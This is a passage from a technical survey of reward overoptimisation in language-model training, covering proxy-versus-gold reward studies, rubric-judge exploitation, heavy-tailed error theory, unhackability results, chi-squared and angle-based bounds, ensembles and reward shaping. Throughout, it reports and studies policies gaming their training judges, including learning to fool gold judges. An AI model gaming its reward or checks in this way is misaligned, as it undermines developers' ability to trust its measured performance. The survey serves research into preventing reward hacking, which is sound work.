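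Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to outputs unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Ordinary noise can't explain the decline, because if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, outputs with higher proxy scores still have higher true reward on average. The slope of true reward on proxy score is $\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})/(\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise}))$, which is always positive.

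Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of preference data lets optimisation go. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, true rewards are independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and no policy can gain more than

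$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The second limit exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the policy learns nothing about the rest. The best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. With $p=1$, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit by only 9 per cent. The KL budget that the authors recommend grows with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times the data justifies about 2.3 more nats. A square-root-of-logarithm curve fitted their measurements with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99.

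### Current models and judges

Recent experiments replace the reward model with a judge that marks each output against a rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science rubrics, using the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to separate test questions. For the medical model with 8 billion parameters, both scores rose until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2 per cent, while the training judge's score went on rising to 72 per cent. The same happened at every model size:

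| Model size | Medical: peak gold score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak gold score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |

The best of 30 noisy checkpoints will exceed an average even if nothing declines, so the medical drops of 3 to 5 points are weaker evidence of a decline than the science drops of 16 to 22. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole gold curve but couldn't bend it downwards. They concede that errors that change along with the policy could bend it, and that the curves alone don't rule out such errors.

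In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three frontier models on 83 per cent of rubric criteria. To assess the latest gains rather than the whole output, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and measured the share that the panel unanimously rejected. During training, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science.

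Part of that climb may have occurred because real improvements had run out, so judging errors made up a larger share of whatever was new. But scores on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark, also peaked at step 200, and the model lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine, and HealthBench scores rose until the end. Even so, judges grading overall quality without a rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

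Some errors are much easier for training to find than others. *CHERRL*, a testbed from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plants known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect verifiers, reports that policies exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. It also describes an experiment in which training on judges that reason before grading produced outputs that fooled the gold judge too, so a rising gold score doesn't prove that quality is rising.

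In some runs the initial period of agreement is short or missing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes GRPO training on legal questions in which average proxy reward rose from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. That fall is only about two standard errors, but on a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007 nats. If that measured whole outputs, accuracy could have changed by at most 6 percentage points, so the figure is probably an average per token, which can be small even when whole outputs have changed a lot.

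These studies use different tasks, judges and measures, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against fitting a universal law to such experiments. The effect has the same direction in all of the studies but starts at different points.

### Errors in the high-reward tail

Errors on the outputs that the proxy scores highest do far more harm than errors elsewhere. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, prove a version of this for the exponential tilt. They assume that true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy and that the proxy only rearranges these values, so that $r_P=f(r_T)$ has the same uniform distribution. For a given β, all such proxies then produce the same KL divergence, and the expected true reward is

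$$\frac{\beta}{e^{\beta}-1}\int_0^1 f^{-1}(u)\,e^{\beta u}\,du,$$

where $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true reward of outputs with proxy reward $u$. The factor $e^{\beta u}$ gives high-scoring outputs exponentially more weight. A perfect proxy yields 0.900 at β = 10. Reversing the order of the best tenth of outputs costs 0.010, but reversing the worst tenth costs about a millionth. The first error also produces overoptimisation, since expected true reward peaks at about 0.925 near β = 27 and then sinks towards 0.9.

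Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy must distinguish excellent outputs from great ones. But the weight in their formula depends on the proxy's score, so the outputs that matter include bad ones that the proxy overrates. The exploit in the earlier example is one of these, and it does much more damage than misranking the best outputs could.

Their experiments refined rubrics by asking a language model what distinguished two responses and adding the answer as a new criterion. Refining with a pair of great responses raised the rubric's accuracy on pairs of strong answers from 40.3 to 45.8 per cent (ties count as errors), while a pair of merely good responses raised it to 42.2 per cent. On weaker answers, the good-pair rubric was more accurate, at 67.9 per cent against 66.7 per cent. Training on the great-pair rubric still produced the better health model, which won 26.5 per cent of comparisons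 with a stronger Qwen3 model, against 22.4 per cent for the model trained on the good-pair rubric. This result supports the theory fairly directly, though accuracy on strong answers isn't the only thing that matters. Using four diverse great pairs instead of four ordinary ones lowered that accuracy slightly, from 49.2 to 47.9 per cent, but raised the win rate from 31.4 to 34.4 per cent.

Best-of-*n* sampling depends even more narrowly on the top scores. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that at *n* = 64, nearly half of selected outputs come from the top 1 per cent of the proxy's ranking. They prove that flaws confined to a top fraction δ of the ranking cannot matter much until *n* approaches 1/δ. In the three-answer example, the exploit occupies the top 0.1 per cent. Expected true reward reaches 0.91 at *n* = 38 and doesn't fall back to zero until *n* is about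 693.

In a public collection with 32 responses per prompt, Gui and colleagues found few failures of this kind, all in code generation. They also used four reward models to score 256 answers to each problem in a mathematics set. When the reward models saw both question and answer, there was no statistically supported decline in accuracy as *n*, the number of answers to choose from, increased. When one of them saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at *n* = 4 and was 6 points lower at *n* = 256. These results are more reassuring than the rubric experiments, but best-of-256 stays within about 4.6 nats of the reference policy, and reinforcement learning can move much further.

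### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

Best-of-*n* uses only the ranking, so it would behave the same if the exploit's proxy reward were 200 instead of 2. With a reward of 200, however, the tilt would already put 96 per cent of the probability on the exploit at β = 0.05. The tilt's behaviour therefore depends on how large errors can get and how rare the large ones are.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$, as it does for power laws but not for normal distributions. The paper's main theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any reward level and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a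 KL divergence from the reference policy below that limit.

The proof only needs a policy that behaves normally almost all the time but produces an output with reward above 1,000 once in a thousand attempts. This raises average reward by about 1. Raising the probability of such outputs from $p$ to $q=0.001$ adds roughly $q\log(q/p)$ nats of KL divergence. That is about 0.013 nats if $p=1000^{-3}$, as under a power law, about 1 nat for an exponential tail with $p=e^{-1000}$, and about 500 nats for a standard normal tail. If the policy instead produces rewards above a million once in a million attempts, the KL divergence falls to about 0.00003 nats for the power law, stays near 1 nat for the exponential tail, and grows a thousandfold for the normal tail.

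If true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps the policy's average true reward close to the reference policy's. The policy therefore has an enormous proxy score but no real improvement in true reward, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. It also implies that the penalised objective has no maximum. The exponential tilt doesn't exist either, because its normalising sum $Z$ is infinite.

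The outcome is much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. The tilt's factor splits into $e^{\beta r_T}$ times $e^{\beta\,\text{error}}$, and independence lets the error factor cancel when the probabilities are rescaled. True reward then has exactly the distribution it would have with a perfect proxy for the same $\beta$, provided that the average of $e^{\beta\,\text{error}}$ is finite. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has no upper bound, its expected value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Errors still reduce the gain in true reward at a given KL divergence. If true reward and error are both normal and the error has three times the variance, the gain is half what a perfect proxy would give.

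Gui and colleagues show that, when true reward is bounded and errors are independent, the true reward that best-of-*n* approaches as *n* grows depends on the tails of the error distribution. With normal errors, true reward approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, which have exponential tails, it levels off somewhere above the average for a random output. With heavy-tailed errors, it falls back to that average, though the decline may not start until *n* is large. In simulations with a mildly heavy-tailed distribution (Student *t* with 30 degrees of freedom), true reward was still rising at *n* = 512.

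To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts generated by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for adversarial texts found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Training the chat model to produce it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model and raise average reward by only about 0.02. These results are evidence of light tails, but they cover only two models, both now old, and the search tested a tiny fraction of all possible texts.

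If proxy errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward, the declines that Gao's team measured would not occur, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence failed. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of true reward but are large only for mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the mean. An output with an extreme score is then nearly always a mediocre one with a large positive error, so selecting for ever higher scores no longer raises true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, the average, but it is actually 1, the top of the mediocre range. Gui and colleagues show that the result can be even worse if errors are normally distributed and largest for bad outputs. In their simulations, best-of-*n* did worse than random selection, even in one case where the proxy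 ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly.

Rubric scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can't be heavy-tailed in this sense. The declines under rubric judges must have another cause. Most plausibly, the judges' errors are concentrated on particular kinds of bad answer, and training makes those answers more common.

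## Conditions under which a gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward

The theorems on independent, light-tailed errors don't help a developer whose judge overrates particular kinds of bad answers. Other guarantees make no assumption about where the errors lie. They depend on how well the proxy and true rewards agree overall and, in most cases, on how far training has moved the policy.

### Unhackable proxies

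The strongest possible guarantee is that no increase in expected proxy reward ever lowers the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise and proved that almost no proxy satisfies it. They call two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_P(\pi)<J_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi').$$

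The proxy and true rewards are *unhackable* on a set of policies if no switch from one policy $\pi$ in the set to another $\pi'$ raises proxy reward and lowers true reward. A proxy with the same expected value for every policy meets this condition trivially, but training on it does nothing.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that some policy stays in the set after any small change to its probabilities. On such a set, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. For a single prompt, the proxy must then be a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant, $r_P=a\,r_T+b$ with $a>0$.

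Expected reward is a weighted sum of output probabilities, so each reward has one fixed direction of fastest increase in probability space. If these directions differ for the proxy and true rewards, some third direction raises proxy reward and lowers true reward, and a policy that can move slightly in every direction can move in that one. The lenient checker from earlier accepts a wrong answer a and a right answer b but rejects c. Moving the probabilities of (a, b, c) from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) raises proxy reward from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers true reward from 0.2 to 0.15.

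Restricting the policies to a finite set changes the result. Suppose the model must give the same answer every time. The three possible policies have proxy rewards 1, 1, 0 and true rewards 0, 1, 0. No switch between them raises one reward and lowers the other, so the lenient checker is unhackable on this set. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave identically, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

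Even then, a developer can't freely leave things out of the reward. In an example from the same paper, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Many natural restrictions still leave a set of policies large enough for the theorem to apply. Examples are the set of all policies with nearly optimal proxy reward, the set of all nearly deterministic policies, and the set of policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. The theorem covers the last of these because even a small neighbourhood allows movement in every direction. A KL limit therefore can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable, though it may reduce the damage.

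Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of policies as a failure even if training would never move from one to the other, and it treats a trivial loss the same as a disastrous one. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice. Weaker guarantees allow a proxy to be hackable but bound how much true reward a given policy can lose.

### Correlation and chi-squared distance

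*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy has lower true reward than the reference policy. In the example with the exploit (proxy reward 2, true reward −1, initial probability 0.001), the tilted policy's true reward falls below the reference policy's at β ≈ 4.4.

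A bound of their type follows from splitting the true reward into two parts. Let $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviations of the rewards under the reference policy. The best straight-line prediction of true reward from proxy reward has slope $\rho\,\sigma_T/\sigma_P$. Whatever it fails to predict is a remainder $e(y)$, which averages zero under the reference policy, is uncorrelated with the proxy and has standard deviation $\sigma_T\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If $\Delta_P$ and $\Delta_T$ are the changes in expected proxy and true reward between the reference policy and a new policy $\pi$, then

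$$\Delta_T=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_P}\,\Delta_P+\sum_y\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)\,e(y).$$

The first term is known once the developer knows the correlation and the two standard deviations. To bound the sum, multiply and divide each of its terms by $\sqrt{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of its two factors:

$$\Delta_T\;\ge\;\rho\,\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_P}\,\Delta_P-\sigma_T\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2},\qquad \chi^2=\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

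The quantity $\chi^2$ is the *chi-squared divergence* of the new policy from the reference policy, which is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-1$ over the new policy's outputs. If no output is more than $C$ times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy, then $\chi^2$ is at most $C-1$.

The theorem that Laidlaw and colleagues publish comes from the same inequality, but they split the proxy instead of the true reward. The result is

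$$\Delta_T\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_T}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_P}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Both bounds hold for any positive correlation and any policy that gives no probability to outputs the reference policy never produces. Whenever the published bound guarantees a gain, it is the stronger of the two. In the exploit example, where the correlation is 0.95, the bounds compare with the actual change as follows.

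| β | Chi-squared divergence | Change in proxy reward | Bound from splitting the true reward | Published bound | Actual change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.125 |
| 2 | 2.3 | +0.40 | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 18 | +0.75 | +0.31 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| 4 | 104 | +1.12 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| 5 | 341 | +1.46 | −0.35 | −0.29 | −0.29 |

Up to β = 4 both bounds guarantee an improvement, and at β = 5 both allow a loss. They are this accurate because the example is close to the worst case. The exploit accounts for 96 per cent of the remainder's variance, and training moves the policy straight towards it. In a real model, the remainder would be spread over many outputs, some better than their proxy reward indicates and some worse, and the bounds would usually be much looser.

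The lenient checker, where the correlation is only 0.25, shows that the published version is useful when correlation is low. As β grows, the tilt raises the probability of the right answer by 0.05. The published bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.025, while the bound from splitting the true reward allows a loss of up to 0.14. One plain gradient step of size 1 lowered that probability by 0.003, and the published bound for that step allows a loss of up to 0.003.

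### Why KL divergence is not enough

The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare outputs that have become common. Laidlaw and colleagues express both as averages over the new policy's outputs. The penalty on an output grows in proportion to the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for KL divergence, but in proportion to the ratio itself for chi-squared. At β = 5, the exploit is 583 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, but the logarithm of that ratio is only 6.4.

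Suppose a rare output has probability $p$ and a true reward $s$ lower than the proxy predicts. It contributes about $s\sqrt p$ to the standard deviation of the remainder. Suppose also that this contribution is fixed at 0.1, so that the correlation is the same however rare the output is, and that training raises the output's probability to 0.01.

| Initial probability | Overestimate $s$ | Loss of true reward | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
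|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in 100 million | 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 10,000 |

The loss grows tenfold while the KL divergence hardly changes. Making the output even rarer would increase the loss without limit, so correlation, standard deviations and KL divergence alone cannot bound it. The square root of the chi-squared divergence grows exactly as fast as the loss. This is the same problem that heavy-tailed errors cause. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise prove, in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, that the damage depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

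KL divergence does give a guarantee if errors have a limited range, as they do when both rewards lie between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the average remainder changes by at most the remainder's range times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. But this bound depends on the worst possible error, however rare, so a high correlation does little to tighten it. In the exploit example at β = 1, the Pinsker bound allows a loss of 0.45, while the chi-squared bounds guarantee a gain.

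### Training with a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues use their bound to derive a training objective equal to expected proxy reward minus $\sigma_P\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$. The penalty is weaker when $\rho$, the correlation between proxy and true reward, is higher. If training raises this objective above its value at the reference policy, true reward has also risen.

The experiment tested chi-squared penalties on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a reward model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Each kind of penalty was run with five random seeds at a range of weights, and the results below are for the best weight.

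| Penalty | Median score from the larger reward model | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | – |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Each penalty prevented the collapse. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the reference policy, the chi-squared models won between 52 and 54 per cent of comparisons. The KL models had a median of 51.5 per cent, but one of the five won only 12 per cent. The difference between the two medians is smaller than the spread of the KL runs, so the better evidence for the chi-squared penalty is that its results were more consistent.

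The experiment doesn't test the guarantee itself. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the weights by their results on the larger reward model, which a developer without true labels couldn't do, and the language-model runs penalised the chi-squared divergence rather than its square root. They also found that a policy trained directly on the larger reward model could hack it, given enough optimisation pressure. The models are small and old by current standards.

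The bound can also fail to certify any progress. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there are cases in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive. In their constructions, much of the disagreement or agreement between the rewards comes from differences between situations that the policy can't influence, which for a language model are prompts.

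In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, the pooled correlation was 0.74, yet a small tilt lowered accuracy on both prompts. At that correlation, the published bound guarantees a gain only if proxy reward rises by at least 0.67 standard deviations per unit of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A small tilt raises it by only 0.10, because nearly all the variation in proxy scores is between prompts, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. On a single prompt, a small tilt raises proxy reward by 1.0 in the same units, so the bound guarantees a gain whenever the correlation on that prompt is positive, in agreement with the covariance identity. A developer can therefore learn more by applying the bound to each prompt separately, but this requires true labels for several outputs per prompt.

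For agents that act over many steps, the penalty has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. Comparing only their action probabilities isn't enough, because a small change in those probabilities can take an agent into situations that the reference policy almost never reached. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising differences in action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in general, whether with KL, chi-squared or another divergence of the same family. In their simulation of insulin dosing, the reference policy scored −72.6 (in thousands), and the best penalties on action probabilities did no better, at −73.4 and −74.8. A chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together reached −47.6. For a model that writes one answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

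### Angles between rewards

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes policies as points and rewards as directions. For one prompt, a policy is the list of its output probabilities. With three possible outputs, the policies fill a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give the same answer. With more outputs, or several steps of action, the triangle becomes a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Expected reward rises at a constant rate in one direction across the whole shape. For a single prompt, that direction is the list of each output's reward minus the unweighted average reward over all outputs. The angle θ between the directions for two rewards is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

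Suppose a model starts with equal probabilities for three answers. A poor answer has proxy and true rewards of 0, a good answer has 2 for both, and a padded answer has a proxy reward of 3 but a true reward of 1. The angle between the two rewards is 49 degrees. Steepest ascent on the proxy moves the probabilities in a straight line until they reach an edge of the triangle of possible probabilities, and then along that edge.

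| Point on the path | Poor | Good | Padded | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| Edge | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Inside the triangle, steepest ascent on the proxy also raises true reward if the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees. At the edge, the poor answer has zero probability, so true reward can no longer rise by shifting probability away from it. Proxy reward can then rise only by replacing good answers with padded ones, which lowers true reward even though the angle is unchanged.

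Proxy reward also rises more slowly after the turn, and Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. If the angle is at most θ, true reward can't fall between policies $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ as long as

$$\frac{J_P(\pi_B)-J_P(\pi_A)}{\|\pi_B-\pi_A\|}\;\ge\;\|\bar r_P\|\,\sin\theta,$$

where $\bar r_P$ is the proxy reward with its plain average over outputs subtracted. The left-hand side is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. The rule is to stop before the first step that fails this test. In the example, the threshold is 1.63. The gain per unit of distance is 2.16 inside the triangle and 0.71 along the edge, so the rule stops at the edge, where true reward is highest.

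The stopping rule has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, and most of those might have kept rising. If the padded answer really were worth 3, the proxy would be perfect, but a developer who knew only that the angle was at most 49 degrees would still stop at the edge and get a true reward of 2.6 instead of 3.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how much reward is lost by stopping early in small simulated environments, such as grids in which an agent moves from square to square. They drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and mixed it with the other in varying proportions to make proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but stopping early lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller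 when θ was small. The researchers knew θ exactly because they had made both rewards. A developer would have to estimate it, and if the estimate is too low, the rule may not prevent a fall in true reward.

The figure of 19.3 per cent depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards and isn't a forecast for language models. The angle also suits language models poorly because it gives every output equal weight, however unlikely. In the exploit example, subtracting the plain averages gives (−1, 0, 1) for the proxy and (0, 1, −1) for the true reward, an angle of 120 degrees. This counts the exploit as heavily as the ordinary answer, which is 899 times as common, so the rule could not guarantee a gain in true reward, even though the tilt raises true reward from 0.10 to 0.49 before it falls. For a real model, nearly all the possible outputs are gibberish, and the angle would mostly measure how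 similarly the two rewards score gibberish.

Weighting outputs by their reference probability removes this problem and gives the previous bound again. The cosine of the angle becomes the correlation $\rho$, the length of the proxy direction becomes $\sigma_P$, and the distance from the reference policy becomes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The condition of Karwowski and colleagues then matches the one under which the published bound of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees that true reward doesn't fall. The two papers prove the same geometric fact with different measures of distance. The weighted measure is more useful for a language model because it reflects what the model writes.

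### The loss from aligning to a proxy

A developer may also want to know how much better the model would have been with the true reward. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, compare the exponential tilt towards the proxy, $\pi_\beta$, with the tilt towards the true reward at the same β, written $\pi^*$. If $\varepsilon=r_P-r_T$ is the proxy's error on an output, their exact formula simplifies to

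$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r_T]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r_T]=-\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}\!\big(r_T,\,e^{\beta\varepsilon}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\big[e^{\beta\varepsilon}\big]}.$$

Optimizing the proxy reduces true reward when the outputs it overrates are worse than average. It does not reduce true reward if the proxy's error is the same for every output or, as in the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, independent of true reward. But independence is hard to defend. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objects that a proxy usually tracks the goal in the ordinary situations that inspired it but may be unrelated or opposed to it elsewhere.

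The error appears in an exponent, so optimisation pressure magnifies it rapidly. In the exploit example, the error is 3 for the exploit and 0 for the other answers. The factor $e^{\beta\varepsilon}$ on the exploit is 20 at β = 1, about 8,100 at β = 3 and 3.3 million at β = 5. The loss relative to training on the true reward is 0.007, 0.21 and 1.13 respectively, so the proxy is almost as good as the true reward at β = 1.

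The formula can also give a negative result. If the proxy is twice the true reward, tilting the reference policy by the proxy moves it further in the right direction than tilting by the true reward at the same β. The resulting policy has higher true reward, but also a larger KL divergence from the reference policy, since the formula holds β fixed and lets the divergence vary.

For bounded rewards, Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the size of the gap is at most

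$$C_\beta\;\sigma_T\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\varepsilon^2]}.$$

Optimising a proxy with a small enough average squared error on the reference policy's outputs therefore gives nearly the same result as optimising the true reward. The error must be smaller when the constant $C_\beta$ is larger, and $C_\beta$ grows with optimisation pressure, so a low average error is reassuring under light pressure but weak evidence under heavy pressure. In the exploit example, the product of the other two factors is 0.029, so the constant must be at least 39 at β = 5 to cover the actual loss of 1.13.

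The results above describe ideal tilts. In experiments on summarisation and safety, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO gained much less reward than the ideal tilt at the same KL divergence, even with the best settings from an extensive search. Best-of-*n* sampling came close to the ideal. The formula is therefore a better guide to best-of-*n* than to the algorithms most developers use for training.

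### Averaging several reward models

The error bound explains why an ensemble of reward models can be a better proxy than any one of its members. If developers train $n$ reward models independently and the models' scores for each output are correct on average, the errors partly cancel, so the typical error of the average score shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap in true reward between the policy tilted towards this average and the policy tilted towards the true reward then shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

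An ensemble works best against an exploit that only some of its members overrate. If one of two models gives the exploit a score of 2 and the other gives it its true reward of −1, the average is 0.5, below the good answer's score of 1. No amount of optimisation pressure would then make the exploit more likely than the good answer. If only one of four models overrates the exploit, the average is −0.25, and the exploit ranks below even the ordinary answer.

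If all the reward models overrate the exploit in the same way, averaging them does not reduce the error. Models trained on the same preferences are likely to share errors, because an annotator's liking for confident prose affects all of them. With a shared error of typical size $b$ and individual errors of typical size $s$, the error of the average of $n$ models is about $\sqrt{b^2+s^2/n}$. If $b$ and $s$ are equal, averaging five models reduces the error by 23 per cent, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it by 29 per cent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not resolve the problem of systematic bias. They cite earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues, who report that ensembles do not eliminate it.

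They also point out that pairwise preferences record which of two answers an annotator liked better, but not by how much. A reward model can therefore fit the preferences well and still have large errors in its scores, and the bound depends on the size of those errors.

### Estimating the quantities in the guarantees

Each of these guarantees requires a measure of how the proxy differs from the true reward (a correlation, an angle or an average error). Developers can estimate this measure only with true labels, and they used a proxy because those labels were scarce. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. In the exploit example, that fraction is 0.099, so the correlation is at least 0.90. Measuring the error still requires true labels.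 Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, or from the method and amount of data that produced the reward model.

Rare outputs make such estimates unreliable. In the exploit example, 100 graded answers from the reference policy will probably include no exploit. If they include none but do include both other kinds of answer, the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the estimated error is zero. The chi-squared bound would then guarantee that true reward rises as much as proxy reward, by 1.46 at β = 5, when it actually falls by 0.29. The mistake comes from the estimated correlation, not the theorem. A 95 per cent chance of including at least one exploit requires about 3,000 graded answers, or about 3 million if the exploit's probability is one in a million.

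Training makes the exploit easier to find. By the time true reward peaks, one answer in ten is an exploit, so a sample of 30 graded answers from the current policy has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one.

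## When a dense reward can replace a final-answer reward

All the guarantees above require an estimate of how far the proxy departs from the true reward. Some dense rewards don't need one because, by construction, they have the same expected gradient as the outcome reward. The outcome reward is treated as the true reward here, so any error in the verifier carries over to the dense reward.

### Potential-based shaping

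In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to add step rewards to a task without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a *potential function* $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every situation, such as a rough measure of closeness to the goal. For a language model, a situation is a *prefix*, meaning the prompt and the steps written so far. If $h_t$ is the prefix after $t$ steps, step $t$ earns the extra reward

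$$F_t=\Phi(h_t)-\Phi(h_{t-1}).$$

(The general formula multiplies $\Phi(h_t)$ by a discount factor, which is 1 when later rewards count in full.) When we sum these rewards over a whole output, each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only $\Phi(h_T)-\Phi(h_0)$ remains. If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished output, the total is $-\Phi(h_0)$, which depends only on the prompt. This shifts the reward of every output to a prompt by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same even if $\Phi$ is a very poor measure of progress.

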